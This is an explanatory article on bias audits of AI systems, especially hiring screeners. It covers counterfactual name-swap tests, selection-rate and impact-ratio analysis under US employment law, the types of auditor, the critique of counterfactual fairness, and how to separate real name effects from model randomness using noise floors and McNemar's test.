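# Third-party bias audits of AI systems: counterfactual swap tests and performance testing by group

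## What a bias audit tests and who carries it out

A bias audit is a structured check of whether an AI system's treatment of people, errors or outcomes differ between groups, such as women and men or older and younger people. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, hospitals use them to flag patients and lenders use them to score borrowers. Any of these systems can disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it. Auditors rely mainly on two tests. In a counterfactual swap test, they run the same case twice, changing only the signal of a personal trait, such as the name on a CV, and compare the outputs. In a stratified performance test, they measure selection rates, errors or accuracy separately for each group across many cases.

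Both tests are simplest to explain in hiring. Suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a model that scores job applications from 0 to 100. An employer, the deployer, buys the model and sets a cut-off of 70, rejecting any application that scores lower. A recruiter reads the rest and decides whom to interview.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about four million job applications processed by pymetrics, a vendor whose clients had their applicants play online games. The games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model turned each applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who scored above 0.5 were labelled "recommend". Employers then chose whom to interview or hire, and typically rejected applicants who were not recommended.

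### Treatment and outcomes

A woman whom the screener rejects might complain that the same application would have passed with a man's name on it, or that women pass less often than men, for whatever reason. A swap test addresses the first complaint. The auditor builds matched pairs, each consisting of two versions of one application that differ only in the name, and looks for pairs in which the decision changes. To address the second complaint, the auditor compares selection rates, which requires a record of who applied, who passed and which group each person belongs to. Data on group membership is often hard to get. Only about 40% of the pymetrics applicants had stated their race.

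US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination complaint, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Both fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of one of those traits. Under the U.S. Code, the trait need only be a motivating factor, even if there were others. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group, which can be unlawful if the employer cannot justify the rule. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under Title VII in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded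 Black applicants and employees. Congress added the burden of proof for such claims to the statute in 1991.

The federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability. A 2025 executive order directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. Former agency leaders disagree, objecting that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's summary of their reply.

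National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when National Law Review covered the agenda.

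An employer would still have reason to compare outcomes across groups, which lawyers call adverse-impact analysis. As National Law Review explained, this is a statistical method, not a legal theory of its own, and lawyers can also use data to prove intentional discrimination. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence from which a court may infer intent. A swap test can show that a woman's name lowers the model's score, but not whether anyone at the employer intended or knew about that effect.

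### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Say 100 men and 100 women apply through the invented screener, and 50 of the men and 38 of the women score above the cut-off. A group's selection rate is the share of it that receives the favourable decision, here 50% for men and 38% for women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

impact ratio for women = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

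An impact ratio compares selection rates rather than counts because groups are rarely the same size. *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's guidance on AI hiring tools, gives an example in which 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass an algorithmically scored personality test. The pass rates are 60% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, so this test would attract attention.

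The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, and it has only ever been a screening device. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio under four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

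The exceptions are needed because the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and five men and four women pass, the ratio is exactly 0.8. If one more woman had failed, it would be 0.6. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% for men and 42% for women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, yet 800 fewer women than men are selected. With only 100 people in each group, the gap behind the 0.76 ratio above falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that complying with it might not be enough to show that a procedure is lawful.

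A low impact ratio does not settle a case either. A person who sues must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. The impact ratio is relevant only to the first step. An employer also cannot raise its ratio by giving women a lower cut-off score, because the U.S. Code forbids different cut-offs by sex or race on employment tests.

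### Why neither test can replace the other

Suppose the vendor has removed names and pronouns from everything the model receives, but the model has learned to penalise career breaks. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 60 in each group would clear the cut-off on their skills and experience. Ten of those 60 men and 22 of those 60 women have taken a long break, and the penalty drops all of them below the line. That leaves 50 men and 38 women, the same ratio of 0.76 as before. An auditor who swaps the names will get identical scores for every matched pair, because the name never reaches the model and any career break appears in both versions.

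Suppose a model deducts five points from any application with a woman's name on it, at a firm where the women who apply happen to be stronger candidates. On merit, 60 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men would pass. The deduction puts ten of those women below the cutoff, so 50 of each group pass and the impact ratio is 1.0. An audit that compared only selection rates would find no disparity, though ten women lost their chance of an interview because of their names. A swap test would reveal the bias, since those ten applications pass when a man's name replaces the woman's.

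The career-break problem also appears in real data from pymetrics. The company's games include no names or overt signs of race, so auditors cannot run the usual swap test, and the company tried to remove bias from each model it built. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the 772 positions where enough Black applicants had stated their race. They counted a position only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

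That is strong evidence that the outcomes were unequal, but it is not evidence that they were unjustified, because the researchers did not measure whether game play predicts performance at work. An employer's defence would depend on whether it does.

### Who does the auditing

The vendor can run either test on its own model, which *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls a first-party audit. The vendor's staff have the code and data and can fix a fault before it affects any applicant. But the vendor also decides what to look for and what to disclose. Deborah Raji, the paper's lead researcher, said in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that companies rarely publicise internal audits. *Outsider Oversight* cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias.

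A customer can also commission an audit. In the running example, the employer would check the model or hire someone to check it, ideally before signing the contract. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classes a customer's audit that uses inside information as a second-party audit. The employer has good reason to do this because, according to the EEOC guidance, it may be responsible under Title VII for a tool that an outside vendor designed, even if the vendor wrongly assured it that the tool was fine.

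In a paid independent audit, the vendor or the employer hires an outside firm. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes one version, which the firm developed for New York City's law on yearly bias audits of hiring tools. The client runs its own bias tests and uploads the documents. BABL AI's auditors inspect them, interview employees, observe some of the analysis and look at samples of the data, and then give a pass, a fail or a request for minor remediation. The auditors do not test the model themselves, so a pass means only that the client's testing stood up to inspection. BABL AI acknowledges that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" in ways its auditors cannot detect.

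Finally, academics, journalists and campaign groups audit systems without being asked to, and they have produced some of the best-known findings of algorithmic bias. Raji and colleagues give the example of Gender Shades, an outside audit of facial analysis systems. Until it appeared, the US government's regular tests of face recognition had not measured differences between demographic groups, so they had missed that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Uninvited auditors have poor access to the systems they study. Some companies have also brought civil suits or invoked anti-hacking laws to stop them from gathering data, as Stanford HAI reported.

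Sources define auditor labels differently. An outside firm paid by the vendor can be a third-party auditor for Raji and colleagues, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an external auditor and reserves "third party" for auditors the organisation did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) classes any auditor under contract to the audited organisation as internal. By contrast, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does not count outside evaluations without adequate access as audits proper, however useful they are. "Third-party audit" on a vendor's website therefore tells readers little unless they know who chose and paid the auditor.

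In the strict sense, a third-party auditor neither built nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. An academic who audits a system uninvited usually qualifies. A paid firm qualifies only if its fee and its next contract do not depend on what it finds.

Some outside researchers rely on the company they are studying for data or funding. Pymetrics supplied the data for the 2026 study under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. In an earlier study, which pymetrics funded, external researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The two results are compatible, because a model can meet a constraint during training and still produce a gap among actual applicants.

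### The model and the workflow

In the running example, an auditor could carry out an audit of the vendor's model without visiting the employer. An audit of the workflow covers the whole path to the decision, including the cut-off, what the recruiter sees on screen and what the recruiter then does.

The difference matters even for a figure as simple as the impact ratio, because the ratio depends on where the employer draws the line. The same scores from the same 200 applicants might give this:

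| Cut-off | Men who pass (of 100) | Women who pass (of 100) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |

The vendor could truthfully report a ratio of 0.90 while an employer with a stricter cut-off gets 0.55. The recruiter's choices can then change the ratio again. If the recruiter interviews 20 of the 50 men and 8 of the 38 women who passed at 70, the ratio for the whole process is 0.40, which no test of the model would show.

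Employers use the same kind of output in different ways. Some pymetrics clients saw a plain recommendation, while others saw a red-yellow-green display or five tiers. Recruiters with fewer applications to review do not always follow the ranking. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) accordingly treats organisations that use AI as audit subjects in their own right, focusing on what they do with its results.

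US rules differ on whether to examine the whole selection process or its parts. Under the 1978 guidelines, the agencies first look at the total selection process, the "bottom line", and usually examine the separate components only if that total shows adverse impact. Under the U.S. Code, a person who sues must tie the disparity to a particular practice, unless the elements of the process cannot be separated for analysis. An audit useful for both purposes needs counts at every stage, from everyone who applied to everyone the recruiter interviewed.

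## Building a counterfactual swap test

### Field experiments on employers

Social scientists ran swap tests on human employers long before anyone ran them on software. In labour-market audit studies, they sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. But researchers can never match two people perfectly, and the actors knew what the study was about, which could have affected how they behaved in interviews. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems by sending written applications instead of people.

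For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan started with CVs that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online. They removed the names and contact details and moved each CV to the other city, replacing its schools and employers with local ones. To choose new names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names that were far more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not see them as distinctively Black names, even though they were in the birth records.

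For most job advertisements, the researchers sent two stronger and two weaker CVs. Within each pair, they randomly gave one CV a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They sent 4,870 CVs in all. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience did.

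In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters used the same method to study particular companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, usually eight per job, in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. The firms contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pools results from several AI models or several kinds of job could likewise miss biases that cancel out.

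Unlike these experiments, a swap test of an AI model can show how a name affects a single application. An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so the researchers sent each employer different CVs and relied on random assignment to even out the differences over thousands of applications. A model that keeps no memory between requests can score the same CV under both names, and the auditor can compare the two scores.

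### From a decision to a matched pair

To test the invented screener, the auditor first chooses which decision to examine, here the pass or rejection at 70, and then collects realistic cases. Many of them should be near the cut-off, because if every CV is hopeless, a biased model and an unbiased one will both reject everybody. Bertrand and Mullainathan had this problem with employers. 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks, which looks like equal treatment but doesn't show whom the employer would have preferred. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup that includes both suitable and unsuitable candidates, so that it can catch a model wrongly promoting people as well as wrongly demoting them.

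Next the auditor chooses a trait and a cue for it, and writes the matched pairs. Here is one pair in full, with sex as the trait and a first name as the cue:

| Part of the application | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily Baker | Greg Baker |
| Post | Customer service team leader | Customer service team leader |
| 2021–2026 | Senior adviser at a broadband company; trained eight new advisers | Senior adviser at a broadband company; trained eight new advisers |
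| 2018–2021 | Adviser at a furniture retailer | Adviser at a furniture retailer |
| Education | Diploma in business administration | Diploma in business administration |
| Skills | Complaint handling, spreadsheets | Complaint handling, spreadsheets |
| Interests | Hiking | Hiking |

Emily and Greg were both on Bertrand and Mullainathan's list of White-sounding names, so swapping one for the other changes the implied sex but not the implied race. The auditor has to change the name everywhere it appears, such as in a cover letter, a file name or an email address.

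In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) built pairs that differ in more cues. In one pair, the first version of an HR administrator's CV names Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) and describes her as "understanding" and a "people manager". The second names Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) and uses "technical" and "technical lead" instead. Both list identical jobs, qualifications and skills. Across 2,484 CVs treated this way, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a recruiter, estimated salaries that averaged $899 more for the male versions.

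Real CVs reveal identity in several ways at once, but "technical lead" and "people manager" also describe different kinds of worker. Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions and varied only the name, honorific and pronouns. Where these changes had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An auditor who starts by varying all the cues at once can't separate the two effects. It is safer to start with pairs that differ only in name, honorific and pronouns, then add other cues one at a time.

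Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so some auditors use a language model. Yashwant and colleagues warn that the model may change how qualified the candidate looks while adding the cue. Their process first produces a neutral CV, then adds a single trait in a separate step, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. The model may not follow those instructions, so the auditor should still compare the finished versions line by line. They also recommend using one family of models to write the CVs and another to score them, in case a model gives higher scores to CVs written in its own style.

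The auditor then decides which output to record. A yes-or-no answer changes only when the score crosses the cut-off. If Greg scores 85 and Emily 75 and both pass, the answers are identical, but the scores show a ten-point penalty that would make a weaker candidate fail. A ranking depends on who else is in the batch. If the recruiter opens only the top ten applications, falling from ninth to eleventh place matters more than falling from 40th to 60th. Since the format can affect how much bias a test finds, the auditor should keep the employer's format and also record any underlying score.

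The same goes for the rest of the set-up, including the model version, its instructions and any software that processes the CV beforehand. If the vendor removes names before scoring, an auditor who feeds names straight to the model will measure a bias that no applicant could encounter. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2 run through OpenAI's developer interface. It acknowledges that the product people use may behave differently, because that product has its own standing instructions and moderation filters.

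Suppose Emily scores 68 and Greg 72. The auditor needs controls before attributing the difference to the name. One is to run Emily's application again unchanged, because many models give varying answers to identical input. The instability floor is how often the decision changes between these identical runs. Another control is to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing hiking with cycling. If that also moves scores by four points, the model may be reacting to any edit.

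The auditor also needs several names for each group, because a gap between Emily and Greg might come from something particular to the name Emily. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex and paired them with surnames to make about 500 full names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group.

### Choosing the cue

Auditors like to swap names because nearly every application has one, but a name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing callbacks with the education of mothers who had given their babies each name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex. So class probably doesn't explain much of the racial gap in either experiment. But both experiments tested human employers,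 and a language model could have learned different associations from its training text.

Names can also be too weak a signal of race. Tonneau and colleagues asked three language models to guess the user's race from prompts containing a Black cue. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black 99.3% of the time. With distinctively Black first names, it did so only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 did so at most 11.2% of the time with names. A name test that finds no gap might therefore mean that the model treats the groups alike, or that it rarely inferred race from the names.

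Asking the model to guess the trait is a useful check, although its guess isn't direct evidence of what drives its other answers. When Keita and colleagues ran this check on CVs that combined names with affiliations and languages, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly almost every time. They identified the White versions as White only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

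Stating the trait outright makes the signal strong, but it also makes it obvious what the auditor is testing, and a model may answer more guardedly. Keita and colleagues cite research in which recent models showed less bias when race and gender were explicit, and other work in which models that passed explicit tests still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates. Few real applicants state their race outright, so finding no bias when race is stated is weak evidence about how a model treats applicants whose race shows only in a name or a way of writing.

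Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest test of how much the choice of cue matters, using 14.8 million prompts. They asked questions whose answers should not depend on the user's race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss, what salary to ask for, or whether an employer was breaking the law by not paying overtime. They signalled race in four ways: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with the model, and a stated label. For gender, they used all of these except dialect. They tested three models on three kinds of advice, which gave nine combinations for each trait.

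In eight of the nine combinations for race, at least two cues clearly pointed in opposite directions, one suggesting that Black users did better and the other that White users did. The count for gender was also eight of nine. Tonneau and colleagues then compared each cue with the direction most cues favoured in the same combination. A single cue differed from the majority 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

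They conclude that an audit using only one cue would get the direction of the gap wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the direction that most cues show isn't necessarily right, and many of the gaps were so close to zero that their direction hardly matters. The clear reversals are harder to dismiss because their margins of error did not overlap.

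Names rarely gave a different result from most cues on race, and never did on gender. For race, dialect gave a different result from the majority in six of the nine combinations, and earlier conversations did in five. An auditor who used only names in this study would usually have reached the majority result, but would have missed what happens to people who write in African American English.

This is partly because a cue changes more than the apparent race of the user. Dialect alters grammar and vocabulary, while an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and brings in other subjects. OLMo 2, an open-source model, had the largest gaps between dialect and standard English of any model tested, even though it never guessed from the dialect that the user was Black. It was responding to how the question was written. The effect on the user is the same whether a model responds to race or to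 wording, but the remedy might differ, so Tonneau and colleagues advise auditors to use several realistic cues and publish the result for each one instead of a pooled average.

### Traits that are hard to swap

An auditor can't signal an applicant's disability by swapping a single word on a CV. Keita and colleagues report that researchers added disability-related awards to a CV and found that GPT-4 ranked it lower. But an award is also an achievement and takes up space, so adding one changes more than the disability signal. Kline and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used membership of an LGBTQ high school club to signal sexual orientation. They gave other applicants a political or academic club to separate the effect of an LGBTQ club from the effect of listing any club. An auditor testing for disability bias could give the comparison CV a similar award from an unrelated organisation.

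Age is hard to change by itself because older applicants usually have longer work histories. Kline and colleagues assigned dates of birth that made applicants 22 to 58 years old and set high-school graduation at 18. Employers contacted applicants over 40 less often, by 0.6 percentage points. Every applicant had two or three previous jobs, which leaves much more of a 58-year-old's adult life unexplained than a 22-year-old's. Filling in the missing decades would give the older applicant more experience. Neither version changes age alone, and an auditor might reasonably run both.

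To swap dialect, the auditor has to rewrite the whole text. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate their prompts into African American English and a native speaker check the results, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". They compared these with the standard English originals rather than a regional White dialect, which would also have suggested a place or a class. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, so a gap in this test shouldn't be reported as a gap between Black and White users in general.

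In medicine, the trait sometimes ought to change the answer. A woman of childbearing age with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test and a man with the same pain does not, so a model that gives them identical advice has made a mistake. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using only health questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. An auditor of a hospital's system can't always do that. Clinicians should decide before the test which cases call for the same answer, and the auditor should check the remaining answers against the correct care for each patient instead of against each other.

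### Swapping a word and changing a life

If the controls hold up, a swap test identifies the effect of a particular cue on a particular system's output for the cases tested. *Counterfactual fairness*, a well-known definition from machine learning, sounds similar but requires more. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Everything that group membership causes would also have to change.

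Their definition requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how the trait and unseen background factors produce the facts on record. Write A for the trait, X for the other recorded facts and Ŷ for the prediction, and let A←a mean "set the trait to a". A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any person with trait a and record x,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

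for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the trait. To calculate the right-hand side, the analyst infers the person's background factors from the record, changes the trait, and then works out what the record and the prediction would have been.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer that can see what car someone drives but not how aggressively they drive it. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, for reasons unrelated to aggression, and have no more accidents than anyone else.

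A swap test can miss counterfactual unfairness, as an invented example shows. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars equals her aggression, plus 2 if she belongs to a particular race, and an insurer charges $500 plus $50 for each point of taste. A woman of that race with an aggression of 3 has a taste of 5 and pays $750. Had she been of another race, her taste would have been 3 and she would have paid $650, so the pricing is counterfactually unfair. A swap test would change only the race on her form. She would still have the same red car, and the formula doesn't use race, so her price would stay at $750.

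A system can pass either test and fail the other. The insurer can correct the unfairness by subtracting 2 points for members of that race before it sets the price, so that she pays $650 in both worlds. But the new formula fails the swap test, because changing only the race on her form removes the correction and raises her price back to $750.

The screener that penalises career breaks passes a swap test for the same reason as the insurer's first formula. If a woman took a break partly because she is a woman, an analyst testing for counterfactual fairness would have to ask what her CV would have looked like had she been a man. Yashwant and colleagues describe matched CVs as exactly the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues had in mind, but this is true only if the trait has not influenced anything the auditor holds fixed, which is doubtful for a work history.

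Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues call specifying the model's equations a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the analyst must also choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. Two analysts could disagree about how many career breaks are due to sex and reach opposite verdicts on the same screener. A swap test needs no such model, which is a large part of its appeal to auditors.

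### Can anyone swap race?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that social scientists widely regard experiments with matched applications as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and that US law and research on algorithmic fairness use the same causal idea. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this idea is mistaken. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and finds that a bank will lend him $50,000 without collateral or identification. She argues that it makes no sense to imagine changing only Murphy's race, because living as a Black man in the United States shaped his education, speech and humour.

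Statisticians had already raised a version of this problem. An experiment needs something the researcher can change, and a person's race is settled long before any employer sees the application. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, answered it by studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. In a hiring experiment, the employer becomes the subject, and the researcher changes the race the employer perceives on reading the CV. The researcher doesn't have to imagine how the applicant's life would have gone with a different race, because the applicant's history is taken as part of the file and the test measures only what the decision-maker does with that file.

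This reply preserves the swap test as an experiment, but the test then leaves out any disadvantage that affected an applicant's record before the employer saw it. As Kohler-Hausmann points out, the reply also assumes that the way a decision-maker perceives a person's race makes no difference to the outcome. The results from Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this assumption is often false for language models, because a name, a dialect and a label for the same group can produce different gaps. An auditor can therefore report how a set of names changed the screener's scores, but has no good grounds for calling that change "the effect of race".

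Kohler-Hausmann does not think the reply goes far enough even for human employers. She argues that the race a reader perceives changes how they interpret the rest of the CV, so two applications can be identical on paper but present different candidates. One of Bertrand and Mullainathan's results fits this view. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones, as if the same credentials counted for less. Kohler-Hausmann still considers these experiments valuable, but she argues that they show discrimination because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, not because the researchers have isolated race.

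Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply the argument to the choice of controls. They cite studies in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about class and criminal record. A researcher who holds class fixed may therefore be removing part of what it is to perceive someone as Black. That choice can be justified only by a view about what fair treatment requires, and they complain that researchers rarely state theirs.

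When a CV contains a career break, an auditor of the screener must choose whether to give both versions the same break. If both include a two-year break, the test shows whether the model treats a man and a woman with that history alike. If women in the applicant pool typically take longer breaks, the auditor could instead give Emily four years and Greg two, and measure how much the model penalises the difference. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the first is a swap test in the ordinary sense, and a vendor could pass it while failing the second.

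## Telling a real effect from noise in swap tests

Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 matched pairs through the screener and 60 are discordant, meaning the same application passes under one name and fails under the other. The flip rate is 6%. If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, the names would explain all 60. But many models answer partly at random, so some of the 60 pairs might have had different results even if the name had stayed the same, and the flip rate doesn't show how many.

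### How often a model disagrees with itself

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents handling simulated patients make different decisions when given the same case. The agent triages a patient, orders tests, receives fixed results, reassesses, prescribes and writes up the case. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each with identical starting material and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs can be paired in 45 ways, so the 16 cases and six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which the software identified as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 374 of them, an instability floor of 8.7%.

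The noise floor was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The model had no criteria for the second decision, so a vague question may explain part of its instability. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. Five other models had overall floors from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors. An auditor therefore can't assume that one model's floor applies to another model, or even that the floor for one decision applies to another decision by the same model.

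Most models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they pick each word, and setting it to zero should make them always pick the likeliest one. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with four models on their own computer, three gave the same answers on repeated runs, and the fourth's rate of disagreement between runs fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. A fifth model, which they reached through a commercial service, still had a rate of 2.3%. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can affect the result, and on a shared service that order can depend on who else is using it. The type of graphics card can also affect the result. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), running one model with faster, less precise arithmetic changed different people's decisions on two types of card. Of the decisions that changed on either card, only 38% changed on both.

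Taking a majority vote over several runs also lowers the noise floor. Voting over five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor, though with only 16 cases the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. But if the employer runs the screener only once per applicant, an audit that uses the vote tests a different system from the one applicants face. Temperature zero has the same drawback if the employer uses a higher setting. A name that lowers the chance of passing from 51% to 49% has little effect when the model samples its answers, but it can change every answer when the model always picks the more likely option. It is better to test with the employer's own settings and measure the noise floor under them.

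### What the flip rate should be if the name has no effect

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how the floor and the flip rate are related. Take one application and let p be the probability that it passes as Greg and q the probability that it passes as Emily. If the two runs are independent, they disagree when Greg passes and Emily fails, or the reverse:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

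Two runs as Greg disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs as Emily with probability 2q(1 − q). These are the floors for the two versions, and their average is

average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

expected flip rate − average floor = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

If the name makes no difference, p equals q and the expected flip rate equals the floor. Otherwise, the expected flip rate exceeds the average of the two floors by the square of the difference between p and q. Suppose an application passes 70% of the time as Greg and 60% as Emily. The floors are 42% and 48%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%. The ten-point penalty for the name Emily raises the flip rate by only one point. A two-point penalty would raise it by 0.04 of a point, which no realistic audit could detect.

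So a system with a flip rate at the floor could still penalize a name enough to keep many people from getting an interview. The auditor also has to measure the floor under both names. Someone who reran only Emily's version would compare a flip rate of 46% with a floor of 48%, and might conclude that changing the name made the model more consistent.

The formula assumes that the two runs are independent, but auditors sometimes link them on purpose. Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices, and giving both versions of a prompt the same seed removes some of the noise. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models whether patients needed a strong opioid. Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer in 17.9% of identical reruns with different seeds, but in only 5.7% of pairs in which the patient's stated race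 or sex changed and the seed did not. The second rate is lower because the seed was shared. When both the patient and the seed changed, the answers differed 19.3% of the time, close to the 17.9% floor. Sharing a seed is good practice, but the resulting flip rate is not comparable with a floor measured using different seeds.

A similar mistake is easy to make with more than two groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) scored each profile under names from six groups and took the gap between the highest and lowest score. In an early draft, they compared this gap with the difference between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. With bell-curve noise and no bias, the expected ratio is 2.25. The proper comparison is with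 the gap between the highest and lowest scores from six identical runs.

### Counting which way the decisions change

A flip rate treats a change that hurts women and a change that helps them as the same thing. Here are the 1,000 pairs again, with the direction included:

| | Passes with woman's name | Fails with woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with man's name** | 480 | 40 |
| **Fails with man's name** | 20 | 460 |

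The applications pass 52% of the time with a man's name and 50% with a woman's, a signed gap of two percentage points in men's favour. The gap comes entirely from the 60 discordant pairs, of which 40 pass only with the man's name and 20 only with the woman's.

McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the name had no effect. In that case each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either name, and the auditor would expect about 30 each way. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

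(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 60 ≈ 6.0

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 6.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time if the name had no effect. The auditor doesn't need to know the noise floor, because noise alone would push decisions in both directions equally.

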